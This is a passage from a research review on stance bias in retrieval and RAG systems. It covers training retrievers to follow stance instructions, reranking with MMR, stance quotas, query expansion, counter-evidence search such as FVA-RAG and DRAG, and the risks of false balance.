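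The method may not make the retriever more sensitive to stance. If a query's vector is roughly the sum of a claim vector and an instruction vector, the subtraction removes the instruction. The retriever would then return on-topic documents from both sides and score well on p-recall. Counting how often documents from the requested side rank above those from the other would show whether the retriever has become more sensitive to stance.

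In a small test of 30 examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote essays for or against a claim. The correlation between an essay's sentiment and the requested side was −0.02 with documents from ordinary search, 0.16 with no documents, 0.21 with documents from the second version of the method, and 0.39 with the correct documents. The second version did better than ordinary search, but hardly better than using no documents.

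The projection also requires separating the perspective from the rest of the query in advance. Zhao and colleagues did this with rules based on the format of their queries. When they asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to do it for 50 queries per dataset, its answers scored between 66 and 78 out of 100 for word overlap with the correct phrases. Many real queries have no separate phrase that states the perspective, because the slant is in a word like "destroy".

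### Training on the wrong side

The most thorough attempt to train retrievers for this task is the August 2026 study by Sparacino and colleagues. They sort documents into four types, illustrated below for the instruction "Find statements rejecting" followed by the claim that raising the minimum wage destroys jobs.

| Type | Topic | Side | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Right | Right | Employment held steady after the increase |
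| Hard negative | Right | Wrong | Small shops cut staff after the increase |
| Semi-hard negative | Wrong | Right | An argument against a claim about nuclear power |
| Easy negative | Wrong | Wrong | An argument for a claim about nuclear power |

Three retrievers were trained on short arguments about 283 claims and tested on 71 other claims, with instructions worded differently from those in training. Each training example had a query, a positive and a hard negative, and the loss was a version of InfoNCE. For a claim with four arguments on the requested side, the stance error is the share of the top four results that are on topic but take the wrong side.

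With this training, Qwen3-Embedding-8B's stance error fell from 39.7% to 2.0%, and the share of its results that were right on both counts rose from 59.7% to 95.0%. Stance error also fell from 45.9% to 9.4% for Instructor-XL and from 38.1% to 8.8% for BGE-Large.

To find out which words in the query the retrievers respond to, Sparacino and colleagues removed one word w at a time and measured how the similarity changed:

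Δ_w = similarity without w − similarity with w

The first measure, directional impact, is the average change in similarity between the query and an argument when a stance word such as "rejecting" is removed from the query. Removing "rejecting" should raise the similarity to supporting arguments, which the query no longer excludes, and lower the similarity to opposing ones. In the trained Qwen model, similarity rose by an average of 0.238 for arguments on the wrong side, meaning the side the full query excludes, and fell by 0.199 for those on the right side. Before training, the change for wrong-side arguments was only 0.036.

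The second measure is the instruction's share of the total change, ignoring plus and minus signs. For example, removing one instruction word might change the similarity by 0.01 and removing the other might change it by 0.03. If the changes for the claim's words add up to 0.12, the instruction's share is 0.04 / 0.16, or 25%. For Qwen, the share rose from 25% to 36% with training. Removing a word can also make the query ungrammatical, so both measures may include effects unrelated to stance.

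### Topical collapse

The trained retrievers returned more arguments that took the requested side but were about something else. Sparacino and colleagues call this topical collapse. On a separate set of arguments written by GPT-5, these off-topic results, known as semi-hard negatives, rose from 5.6% of Qwen's results to 12.9%. Training was still worthwhile on that set, since the stance error fell from 28.9% to 1.5%.

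The choice of negatives probably explains the collapse. A hard negative has the same topic as the right document, so only stance distinguishes them. Each batch also contained arguments about other claims, but with just eight examples per batch, training only weakly penalized getting the topic wrong.

The word-removal results are weaker evidence of collapse than they may seem. The stance words now have a larger effect, so the claim's share of the total would fall even if its own words had as much effect as before. But for one query about whether Shakespeare wrote his plays, the effect of the topic's nouns did fall almost to zero.

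To prevent the collapse, Sparacino and colleagues trained on equal numbers of hard, semi-hard and easy negatives, keeping the total at 31,800 examples. In a further version, they replaced half of the hard negatives with arguments that a language model had rewritten to take the opposite side in nearly the same words. In one original argument, the claim that Atlantis was real is false because there is no archaeological evidence for it. In the rewritten argument, the claim is true because the lack of evidence fails to disprove it. The similar wording gives the retriever fewer incidental differences between the two sides to learn from.

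The table shows the results for Qwen. "Hard only" is the first training method, and "balanced" includes the rewritten arguments. AVeriTeC contains arguments about fact-checked claims, and ArgTumour covers treatments for a brain cancer.

| Test set | Training | Right topic and side | Right topic, wrong side | Wrong topic, right side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out claims | None | 59.7% | 39.7% | 0.5% |
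| | Hard only | 95.0% | 2.0% | 2.5% |
| | Balanced | 95.6% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| GPT-5 arguments | None | 62.8% | 28.9% | 5.6% |
| | Hard only | 84.9% | 1.5% | 12.9% |
| | Balanced | 85.7% | 2.7% | 11.0% |
| TFU Evaluation | None | 62.8% | 33.5% | 2.3% |
| | Hard only | 82.4% | 3.9% | 11.7% |
| | Balanced | 84.5% | 6.2% | 7.8% |
| AVeriTeC | None | 53.1% | 33.0% | 9.3% |
| | Hard only | 65.0% | 3.0% | 29.2% |
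| | Balanced | 67.0% | 4.2% | 26.2% |
| ArgTumour | None | 66.6% | 19.3% | 12.3% |
| | Hard only | 63.9% | 3.7% | 32.4% |
| | Balanced | 69.0% | 3.3% | 27.8% |

Balancing helped on every set, but only by one to five points, and it usually brought a few more wrong-side arguments back into the results. On AVeriTeC and ArgTumour, more than a quarter of the results were still off topic. Some of those may be relevant, because an argument counts as off topic whenever it belongs to a different claim, even a closely related one. ArgTumour has only 14 claims, so its figures are imprecise.

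The smaller models couldn't reliably both stay on topic and match the requested side. On TFU Evaluation, balancing with rewritten arguments reduced BGE-Large's off-topic results on the requested side from 20.7% to 8.5% but raised its stance error from 12.4% to 23.2%. Instructor-XL's stance error rose from 17.5% to 31.4%, and its share of fully correct results fell from 70.2% to 63.0%.

Adding a little BM25 to the score can bring results back on topic. On AVeriTeC, giving BM25 15% of the weight raised Qwen's fully correct results from 67.0% to 70.1%, though the stance error rose from 4.2% to 7.0%. BM25 helps because an article about the wrong drug or politician usually lacks the names in the query.

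### A reranker that undid the gain

Sparacino and colleagues tried Qwen3-Reranker-8B without extra training. On the held-out claims, it reduced the untrained retriever's stance error only from 39.7% to 38.5%, even though rerankers did best on NevIR.

When the reranker reordered results from the trained retriever, the stance error rose from 2.0% to 35.3%. The share of fully correct results fell from 95.0% to 64.5%, which erased most of the 35-point gain from training. The reranker removed almost all the off-topic results, so it seems to have detected topic well but mostly ignored the requested side.

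This result comes from one reranker, and a reranker trained on stance could do much better. NevIR is also a different task, because its questions concern a detail that differs between two passages, while here an instruction specifies which of two relevant arguments to find. But a developer who adds a standard reranker to a stance-aware retriever could lose most of the benefit without noticing, especially if they measure only topical relevance.

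### Whether opposing arguments are harder to find

If retrievers favor documents that agree with the claim in the query, requests for opposing arguments should fail more often than requests for supporting ones. In Sparacino and colleagues' detailed results, models before training had a higher stance error on opposing requests in 15 of 18 combinations of model and test set. The table shows the results for the untrained Qwen model.

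| Test set | Stance error, opposing requests | Stance error, supporting requests | Opposing share of arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out claims | 43.0% | 36.3% | 51% |
| GPT-5 arguments | 31.4% | 25.6% | 59% |
| Qwen3-8B arguments | 38.7% | 24.2% | 56% |
| TFU Evaluation | 38.1% | 28.5% | 56% |
| AVeriTeC | 33.4% | 32.4% | 63% |
| ArgTumour | 18.3% | 21.8% | 59% |

Qwen was wrong more often when asked for opposing arguments (31% of the time) than when asked for supporting ones (26%), although the mix of arguments in the GPT-5 set should have produced the reverse. In that set, 59% of the arguments oppose their claims, so a retriever that returned on-topic arguments but ignored the instruction would be wrong about 41% of the time when asked for opposition and 59% when asked for support. Compared with that retriever, the instruction helped Qwen much less when it asked for opposing arguments.

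The reranker widened the difference in stance error between opposing and supporting requests. With the untrained retriever on held-out claims, its error was 46.5% for opposing requests and 30.5% for supporting ones. Training the retriever on hard negatives cut these rates to 2.3% and 1.8%, nearly closing the gap.

These results, like those for PIR's neutral queries, could come from either stance matching or a fixed skew, because each claim appears in only one form. Supporting arguments may also repeat more of the claim's words.

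For now, someone who wants opposing arguments may get better results by typing the opposing claim than by asking for arguments "against" the original one. Chen and Choi found that retrievers returned more passages on a side when the query stated that side's view. Similarly, *MULTI3IR* (2026), a benchmark for searching text and images, found that the top 20 results of three retrievers concentrated on one perspective, but that using a description of each perspective as a separate query recovered documents the original query had missed.

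### What the retriever may be recognizing

A trained retriever can also do well on a stance test by recognizing the style of documents on one side, without comparing them closely with the claim. Researchers have measured this problem in a related task, contradiction retrieval, where the query is a statement and the retriever should return passages that contradict it.

Xu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *SparseCL*, argue that cosine similarity is unsuited to the task. A statement, its paraphrase and its contradiction all lie close together, but only the contradiction should rank highly. Their method adds a second score, based on how concentrated the difference between two specially trained vectors is:

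sparsity = (√D − ‖x‖₁/‖x‖₂) / (√D − 1)

Here x is the difference between the vectors, D is how many numbers x contains, ‖x‖₁ is the sum of their absolute values and ‖x‖₂ is the ordinary length of x. With four numbers, (2, 0, 0, 0) scores 1 and (1, 1, 1, 1) scores 0, although both have a length of 2. The idea is that a contradiction changes one fact and therefore changes a few numbers by a lot, while a paraphrase changes many numbers slightly.

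The added score raised search quality (where 1 is perfect) from about 0.60 to 0.91 on one set of contradictions written by GPT-4 and to 0.97 on another. It helped less on counterarguments from a debate website, where search quality rose from 0.658 to 0.704.

Banerjee and Usbeck (2026), in *MOLDCAST*, checked how much of this gain depends on the query. They replaced each query's specially trained vector with the average of all of them, so a passage got the same added score for every query. The method still kept 79% of its gain on the counterarguments, and 28% and 63% on the two GPT-4 sets. Their own method kept between 79% and 95%. Much of the gain therefore came from favoring passages that look like contradictions, regardless of the query.

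They then built a test from Wikipedia edits in which every sentence is the right answer to one query and the wrong answer to another, so a method can't do well just by favoring certain sentences. Xu and colleagues' method ranked the right sentence above the wrong one for 12.1% of queries, and the newer method did so for 39.9%. Most of the edits changed a number, so this tests factual detail more than argument.

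The arguments used by Sparacino and colleagues may offer a similar shortcut. All the examples they print for the Shakespeare claim begin by stating their side, mostly with "The claim is true because" or "The claim is false because". A retriever could learn to match "disproving" with "false" without using the reasoning that follows. This might also contribute to topical collapse, since the same openings would appear in arguments about every claim. The rewritten arguments don't remove the shortcut if the opening changes along with the side, as it does in the Atlantis example.

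If most of the arguments have this form, the 2.0% stance error is probably a poor guide to performance on news articles, which seldom state their side so plainly. The untrained retriever's 39.7% would also look worse, because the answer was in the first few words. Deleting the openings and testing again would show how much they matter.

### Counter-evidence or more agreement

A reliable stance-aware retriever would help a search agent check its hypothesis. Xiao and Yu told agents to look for evidence against their leading answer, but the agents had only a keyword search tool. With a stance-aware retriever, an agent could request opposing evidence directly instead of guessing which words it contains.

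The same retriever could also show people less of what they disagree with. On TFU Evaluation, when the instruction asked for supporting arguments, 28.5% of the untrained Qwen model's results were opposing ones. After balanced training, that fell to 7.6%. This improves search for someone collecting arguments for a debate. But a news service could infer a reader's politics from past clicks and add "supporting" to every query, and the reader would then lose most of the opposing articles that an ordinary retriever returns by mistake.

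Tools that label stance can also be used either to balance search results or to skew them. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Factual Yet One-Sided*, added accurate but one-sided documents to a collection covering 210 controversial questions. When these made up an average of 18.9% of the documents on a topic, the answers of all four language models they tested shifted toward the side the added documents favored. Their defense labels the stance of each retrieved document and gives the model two supporting documents, two opposing ones and one neutral one. Someone who wanted one-sided answers could use the same labels to select five documents from one side.

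A retriever that finds the requested side doesn't check whether that side is right, so even an honest request for counter-evidence can mislead. If a user requests evidence that Shakespeare didn't write his plays, a retriever that works perfectly returns arguments such as the shakiness of his surviving signatures. A reader or agent who sees only those results could end up with less accurate beliefs than before the search. Requesting both sides would reduce this risk, although equal numbers of arguments could still make a weak case look strong.

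It is also unclear how stance training affects ordinary queries, which contain no instruction. Sparacino and colleagues trained and tested their retrievers with explicit requests. A retriever made more sensitive to words like "disproving" might also respond more strongly to the slant in "Why does raising the minimum wage destroy jobs?" It would then favor agreeing documents more, even for people who never asked for a side. Running Tang and colleagues' paired political queries through the same retriever before and after stance training would test this.

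## Ways of returning evidence from more than one side

A stance-aware retriever returns opposing evidence only to people who ask for it, and most people don't ask. Other methods try to return more than one side by default, by reordering the results, changing the query, or searching for evidence against a draft answer. Labeling each document's stance and returning some documents from each side gives the clearest improvement. This works for questions on which people reasonably disagree, but on a settled question it can give a weak case as much space as a strong one.

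### Reranking for variety

Maximal marginal relevance (MMR), a method from 1998, builds a results list one document at a time. It favors documents that resemble the query and penalizes those that resemble a document already on the list. At each step, it picks the document d with the highest

score(d) = λ × sim(d, q) − (1 − λ) × max sim(d, s)

Here sim is a similarity such as the cosine, q is the query, and the maximum covers every document s already on the list. The constant λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much relevance counts relative to variety. If λ is 1, MMR gives the ordinary ranking.

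Suppose a search for "Does raising the minimum wage destroy jobs?" finds four documents, and λ is 0.5. The numbers are invented.

| Document | Finding | Similarity to the query | Similarity to the restaurant study | Score for second place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study of restaurants | Job losses | 0.90 | | |
| Critics' reply to the study | No job losses | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.015 |
| News report on the study | Job losses | 0.86 | 0.95 | −0.045 |
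| Survey of small shops | Job losses | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.150 |

The list starts empty, so the restaurant study ranks first on relevance alone. The survey ranks second because it is the least similar to the study. If the survey's similarity to the remaining two documents is also 0.50, their scores don't change, so the reply comes third and the news report last.

MMR rightly moves the news report down, since it repeats the study. But it also moves down the critics' reply, which discusses the same restaurants in much the same words. The top two results showed both sides in the ordinary ranking, but after MMR they are the study and the survey, which both found job losses. The formula doesn't use the documents' findings, so if the survey had found no job losses, the same scores would have put both sides in the top two.

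Agrawal, Nakkiran and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation Must Move Beyond Factual Grounding to Represent Diverse Opinions*, make the same objection in general terms.

In Chen and Choi's tests on their BERDS benchmark, MMR also mostly worked best when it changed the ranking little. They tried five values of λ between 0.5 and 0.99 and kept the best for each retriever and collection. The best value was 0.95 for Contriever on the web collection Sphere, and 0.95 or 0.99 for BM25 on every collection. In the example above, a λ of 0.95 would leave the critics' reply in second place, as in the ordinary ranking.

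### Choosing documents by stance

Yang and colleagues compared MMR with their own rule, which returns two supporting documents, two opposing ones and one neutral one. A small classifier labels the top 20 results, and the rule selects the highest-ranked documents of each kind. If there are too few of one kind, the search for more extends to rank 50. Any places still empty go to the highest-ranked documents left.

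They used the collections to which they had added accurate but one-sided documents. A language model judged whether each answer was for (+1), against (−1) or neutral (0). The table shows the average scores when the added documents made up 18.9% of the documents on a topic.

| Documents given to the answering model | Supporting documents added | Opposing documents added |
|---|---|---|
| Top five | 0.373 | −0.325 |
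| Top five, with an instruction to weigh both sides | 0.256 | −0.291 |
| Random five of the top 20 | 0.330 | −0.234 |
| Five chosen by MMR | 0.197 | −0.148 |
| Two for, two against, one neutral | 0.153 | 0.038 |
| Two for, two against, one neutral, with the instruction | 0.024 | 0.019 |

The instruction did little by itself, because a model can't use evidence that it wasn't given. MMR helped more, and selected slightly fewer of the added documents than the stance rule did. But removing some documents from one side doesn't guarantee that documents from the other side are included. Answers based on MMR's selection still leaned clearly against the claim when the added documents opposed it. When the added documents supported the claim, the difference between MMR and the stance rule was too small to distinguish from chance.

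The stance rule depends on the classifier, which mislabeled at least one of the five chosen documents for 23% to 31% of the questions. Most of its errors mistook one side for the other. A language model wrote the added documents, and real articles may be harder to label. In the collection without added documents, answers had almost no average lean, so there was little to correct. The stance rule and instruction still raised the rating for coverage of arguments from 4.0 to 4.5 out of 5, with no detectable loss of accuracy.

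A stance quota returns two documents from each side, regardless of which side the query supports or the retriever favors. This removes both stance matching and fixed skew, provided the stance labels are correct and the retriever can find enough documents on both sides.

Agrawal and colleagues argue that the results of a search about people's opinions should reflect how common each opinion is, rather than include equal numbers from each side. Their system has a language model label the opinions in each document before indexing. They measured how much the distribution of sentiments in the results would have to change to match that of the whole collection. On seller forums and hotel reviews, the labels reduced this gap by 18% to 48%. On the forums, however, the share of business-size groups represented in the results fell from 78% to 68%, even though the results covered a wider range of opinions.

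### One search for each viewpoint

Unlike reranking, query expansion can help when the first search misses a side entirely, because it runs further searches. In Chen and Choi's version, GPT-4 writes several viewpoints on the question, each a few sentences long, and the retriever searches for each one. The system takes the top passage from each search in turn, then the next from each, skipping duplicates, until it has five passages.

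This method uses stance matching, since queries worded for different sides should retrieve a mixture of passages from those sides. Chen and Choi say this partly explains its gains. The table shows the share of BERDS questions for which the top five passages covered every side.

| Collection and retriever | Original results | MMR | One search per viewpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, BM25 | 8.2% | 8.0% | 10.4% |
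| Wikipedia, DPR | 6.2% | 6.1% | 6.7% |
| Wikipedia, Contriever | 14.4% | 15.5% | 14.8% |
| Sphere, BM25 | 24.7% | 25.4% | 26.2% |
| Sphere, DPR | 3.9% | 2.6% | 2.0% |
| Sphere, Contriever | 30.6% | 33.6% | 33.7% |
| Google results, BM25 | 21.6% | 21.2% | 25.0% |
| Google results, Contriever | 26.4% | 26.6% | 24.8% |

MMR improved coverage in four of the eight cases and query expansion improved it in six, but the gains were small. Both methods made DPR worse on Sphere. DPR seldom finds relevant web passages, and neither method can fix that.

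Two simpler changes improved on Contriever's results on Sphere more than either remedy did. Returning ten passages instead of five raised full coverage from 30.6% to 45.7%, and replacing Contriever with NV-Embed-v2, a much larger retriever, raised it to 39.5% with five passages. Chen and Choi didn't try those remedies on NV-Embed-v2, so it isn't known whether the gains would combine.

One weakness is that the viewpoints may not represent both sides. For the question of whether more choice leads to unhappiness and stress, the answer in each of GPT-4's first three viewpoints is that it does or may. They concern indecision, overload and regret, so they differ in content but not in stance, much like the documents that MMR picks. The system takes one passage per viewpoint in order, so three of the five places go to passages found by searches worded for the same side.

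*DIVERGE* (2026) also searches by viewpoint, but uses a language model to turn a candidate answer into a question that the answer would fit. This may make the query less assertive, though a question can still presuppose its answer.

A simpler method would be to search once for the claim and once for its opposite, and take results from each in turn. Two people who start from opposite claims would then get the same mixture, which would remove stance matching. The fixed skew would remain. In the earlier example, where a right-leaning query's results had a lean of +0.2 and the matching left-leaning query's had a lean of 0, everyone would get a mixture with a lean of +0.1. Leung and Urminsky's broadened search results, which changed people's average beliefs, worked in a similar way.

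### Rewriting the query

Many RAG systems already have a language model reword the user's query before searching. Goyal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Masking or Mitigating?*, tested whether this reduces a retriever's biases. They used six retrievers and five methods:

- a plain rewrite of the query
- HyDE, in which a language model writes an imaginary passage that answers the question, and the system searches for real passages like it
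- Query2Doc, which adds such a passage to the original query
- versions of HyDE and Query2Doc in which the language model first trains on the source document

The plain rewrite cut the overall measure of bias by 54%, and the other methods cut it by 20% to 30%. Goyal and colleagues measured preferences for short documents, early answers, literal matches and repeated names. They did not measure stance, so the 54% reduction is not evidence that rewriting reduces stance matching.

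The figure may also overstate the improvement in the biases it does cover. For each of 200 pairs of documents, Goyal and colleagues took the difference δ between the scores of the document with the favored feature and the one without it. Their measure of bias was the size of the t-statistic:

t = average of δ / (standard deviation of δ / √200)

If the average difference is 0.02 and the standard deviation is 0.04, t is 7.1. If rewriting makes the scores noisier and doubles the standard deviation, t falls to 3.5, although the retriever favors the same documents by the same average amount.

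Something like this seems to have happened, since after the plain rewrite, scores correlated more strongly with how early the answer appeared and how often the query's words were repeated. The rewrite also barely helped when a document without the answer had all the favored features. Contriever still ranked the document with the answer higher in only 0.8% of those pairs, and another retriever, COCO-DR, improved from 2.0% to 3.6%. HyDE with extra training raised COCO-DR to 26.0%, but that training used the document the test pair came from, which a search engine couldn't identify in advance.

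Rewriting a query could weaken or strengthen the search's preference for documents that agree with it. In "Why does raising the minimum wage destroy jobs?", replacing "destroy" with "affect" removes a slanted word, and Microsoft's AI-assisted Bing broadened some slanted queries in this way. With HyDE, a language model may well respond to the original question with a passage explaining the job losses, and the search would then look for similar passages. Researchers could test these effects by applying each rewriting method to Tang and colleagues' paired political queries and measuring the gap again.

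### Searching for evidence against a draft answer

Ravishankara (2025), in *FVA-RAG*, describes a system that answers first and then tries to prove itself wrong. One of the test questions asks whether doctors recommend defibrillation for a cardiac flatline. The system works as follows:

1. It searches with the user's question and drafts an answer. Here the draft says yes, because a shock can restart the heart, as it does on television.
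2. It writes "kill queries" based on the question and the draft, meant to find refutations, retractions and other contrary evidence.
3. It runs those queries on the same collection.
4. A classifier estimates the probability that each new passage contradicts the draft. If the highest probability is at least 0.5, the system treats the draft as refuted.
5. It then writes a new answer from both sets of passages. Here the new answer says that guidelines recommend CPR for a flatline and not defibrillation.

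Ravishankara tested this on the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, many of which invite a common misconception, and compared it with two other systems. In Self-RAG, a model checks whether its passages are relevant and support its answer. CRAG searches again if the evidence looks weak. All three systems used GPT-4o and had the same search limits. The second collection contained more counter-evidence than the first.

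| System | Correct answers, first collection | Correct answers, second collection |
|---|---|---|
| Self-RAG | 71.1% | 72.2% |
| CRAG | 71.4% | 73.9% |
| FVA-RAG | 79.8% | 80.1% |

The improvement is unlikely to be due to chance, but it wasn't uniform. On the second collection, FVA-RAG correctly answered 124 questions that Self-RAG got wrong, but got 60 wrong that Self-RAG answered correctly.

Ravishankara says that retrievers favor evidence for the user's premise, and calls this retrieval sycophancy. But Ravishankara assumes this bias without measuring it, and doesn't report which side the first set of passages took or compare opposite versions of a question. A wrong draft could come from GPT-4o itself rather than from the passages, and the experiment didn't include an ordinary RAG system for comparison.

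The results also suggest that counter-evidence explains only part of the gain. In the myths and fairy tales category, FVA-RAG revised 5 of 21 drafts but answered 8 more questions correctly than Self-RAG. At least three of those extra correct answers must have come from drafts it did not revise, perhaps because its prompts differed from Self-RAG's. With the collection that contained more counter-evidence, FVA-RAG made 39 more revisions overall but gave only two more correct answers.

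Letting one passage overturn a draft is risky because the classifier detects only contradiction, and a false passage can contradict a correct answer. Suppose the system checks three passages, and each independently has a 5% chance of wrongly appearing to refute a correct draft. The system would then needlessly revise about 14% of correct drafts. TruthfulQA favors a system that readily revises its drafts, because many of its questions invite a wrong answer. On ordinary questions, where most drafts are right, such a system could introduce more errors for each one it corrects. Xiao and Yu's instruction to search for contrary evidence also had mixed results, helping most of the agents they tested but making one less accurate.

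### Debates about what to search for

*Removal of Hallucination on Hallucination* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes DRAG, which uses two debates, first about the search queries and then about the answer. Each involves three copies of a language model, two as debaters and one as judge. In the first debate, one copy defends the current queries as sufficient, the other proposes dropping or adding queries, and the judge picks between them. In the second, one copy argues from the retrieved passages, the other starts with only what the model learned in training, and the judge chooses an answer.

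The system, which used Llama 3.1 8B, answered 500 questions from each of six datasets. The table shows the percentage of answers that exactly matched the reference.

| Dataset | Ordinary RAG | Retrieval debate only | Answer debate only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 38.2 | 38.2 | 34.4 | 36.8 |
| TriviaQA | 60.8 | 57.2 | 60.4 | 60.8 |
| PopQA | 37.6 | 39.6 | 37.6 | 38.6 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 14.8 | 16.0 | 26.0 | 28.8 |
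| HotpotQA | 25.8 | 28.2 | 30.2 | 30.8 |
| StrategyQA | 62.6 | 64.6 | 68.8 | 69.2 |

DRAG helped most on the last three datasets, which require several steps of reasoning, and most of that gain came from the answer debate. The retrieval debate changed accuracy by −3.6 to +2.4 points and seldom widened the search, ending with an average of only 1.06 to 1.17 queries per question.

In DRAG's debate, the opponent criticizes queries for missing information, not for favoring a side. That suits a question that needs two facts from two articles. But if a slanted query returns five detailed articles about job losses, both debaters could agree that the information is sufficient. Asking the opponent to give the strongest case against the current answer would bring DRAG closer to FVA-RAG, but the DRAG experiments didn't include this.

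### What the methods cost

The table compares the extra work each method requires. For MMR and query expansion, relevance is the share of Contriever's top five passages from Sphere that supported any side. That share was 55.3% before either change.

| Method | Extra searches and model calls | Effect on relevance |
|---|---|---|
| MMR | None, if the index already holds the document vectors | Fell to 54.4% |
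| One search per viewpoint | One call to write the viewpoints, then a search for each | Fell to 54.9% |
| Stance quota | A small classifier reads 20 documents, with no calls to a large model | Rating of the answers rose from 4.72 to 4.88 out of 5 |
| FVA-RAG | A second round of searching, a step to write queries, a classifier, and a new answer for 24% to 29% of questions | Not reported |
| DRAG | 10.4 model calls and 2.1 searches per question on StrategyQA | Not reported |

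Labeling 20 documents for the stance quota took 0.09 seconds on a graphics processor, about 1.5% of the time the model needed to write an answer. On an ordinary processor it took nearly a second, or about 16%. The stance quota is therefore practical for most systems that already write an answer, but the delay would be noticeable in a search engine that aims to respond in a fraction of a second.

MMR reduced relevance in all eight of Chen and Choi's cases. The drop was less than a twentieth in six of them, about a tenth for Contriever on Wikipedia, and about a quarter for DPR on Sphere. Query expansion sometimes improved relevance. With BM25 on the Google results, the share of relevant passages rose from 37.3% to 44.9%, probably because a viewpoint of several sentences gives a word-matching system more words to match.

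### When equal space misleads

The main objection to returning both sides is that one of them may be wrong. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) defines false balance as presenting opposing views as equally credible when the evidence clearly favors one. False balance often results from journalists trying to be fair. According to the paper, equal treatment is acceptable for opinions and interpretations but not for checkable facts.

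Giving both sides equal space can mislead readers even when they are told how expert opinion is divided. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, told participants exactly how many experts on a panel took each side of an issue. Some participants also read comments from two experts who disagreed. These participants were less able to distinguish issues on which the experts largely agreed from issues on which they didn't. A search tool that adds "most experts agree" above an evenly split list may therefore not fully undo the effect of the list.

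Such a statement can still reduce the distortion, even if it doesn't remove it. In experiments on climate change described by Northwestern University (2022), people gave less weight to those who deny climate change after reading a statement that emphasized the expert consensus.

*Paracetamol in pregnancy* describes news coverage of a US announcement in September 2025 that linked the painkiller to autism. According to the review, reports presented the president's warnings and scientists' rebuttals as equally valid, much as earlier coverage of the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine had done.

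A stance quota could produce the same result automatically. If a user asked whether smoking causes lung cancer, a search system with a quota would look for two documents that deny that it does. If the top 20 results had none, the system would search down to rank 50 and move any it found into the top five. The stronger the evidence for one side, the further down the ranking the system would have to search for the other. Yang and colleagues tested the quota only on questions without a widely accepted answer.

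The usual alternative is to give each side space in proportion to the evidence for it. The science writer Boyce Rensberger, quoted in *A dangerous balancing act*, describes balance as "apportioning weight according to the balance of evidence". Journalists call this weight-of-evidence reporting. *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism* cites earlier studies in which it limited the damage that misleading articles did to readers' attitudes.

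A retriever can't easily weigh the evidence on each side, because the number of documents on a side is a poor measure of its evidence. Forty articles may report the same weak study, while a single review may summarize a hundred good ones. Matching the share of opinions in the collection, as Agrawal and colleagues propose, suits questions about what people think but not questions about what is true. For factual questions, it would be more practical to rank systematic reviews and statements from expert bodies higher, though someone would have to choose which bodies to trust and could choose wrongly.

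Removing the weaker side altogether also has drawbacks. Someone who has heard that vaccines cause autism needs a page that states the claim and explains why it is false, and a filter that removes every page mentioning the claim would remove that page too. Experts have also been wrong, and people can't learn of a good objection from a search that never returns it.

It isn't clear whether false balance affects language models as it affects people. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*, misleading documents made answers to health questions much less accurate, but models could stay accurate when the retrieved documents also included helpful evidence. This suggests that models can sometimes pick the better-supported side when documents disagree.

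Models also don't necessarily become neutral when the user is doubtful. Cheon (2026), in *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, tested three small open models on climate change, vaccines and evolution. When users voiced skepticism about climate change, none of the models moved toward treating the science as an open debate, and Llama 3.1 8B stated the consensus more firmly, though its rebuttals of vaccine myths became weaker. The models answered without retrieved documents. A direct test of the effect of retrieval would give a model equal numbers of documents on each side of a settled question and check whether its answer became less definite.

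### Matching the method to the question

"Should the government raise the minimum wage?" is partly a question of values. People who agree about the effect on jobs may still disagree about how much job security to trade for higher pay. Giving each side equal space does little harm here, so a stance quota is a good choice. If the first results miss a side, the system can run a separate search for each side instead. Systems that can't label stance can use MMR, though it is less effective.

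Whether raising the minimum wage destroys jobs is a factual question, though the answer may depend on the size of the increase and the local economy. Searching once for evidence that it does and once for evidence that it doesn't would help to find the relevant studies. The answer should then depend on the quality of those studies, and it need not be a compromise between the two sides.

A question that assumes something false, such as Ravishankara's example "What are the health benefits of eating glass?", needs evidence from one side. Returning equal numbers of pages for and against eating glass would be absurd. The system needs to check whether the premise is true and correct it if it isn't, as FVA-RAG tries to do. If the premise is true, as in "Why does smoking cause lung cancer?", a search for evidence against it should find nothing convincing, and the system should then answer the question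 as asked.

A retriever trained to follow stance instructions suits a request for one side, such as "studies that found no job losses from minimum wage increases". If a language model writes the answer, it can list those studies and add a sentence noting that other studies found the opposite.

The system has to recognize which kind of question it has received, and the wording doesn't always show this. "Minimum wage job losses" could be a request for one side or a neutral search for data. Agrawal and colleagues note that even a factual question, such as one about shipping rates for small parcels, can retrieve complaints about the rates alongside the official list. The experiments described here mostly use questions of one kind, which avoids this difficulty. A realistic test would mix the kinds and count how often a system presented a settled question as having two sides or challenged a true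 premise, as well as how often it found a missing side.
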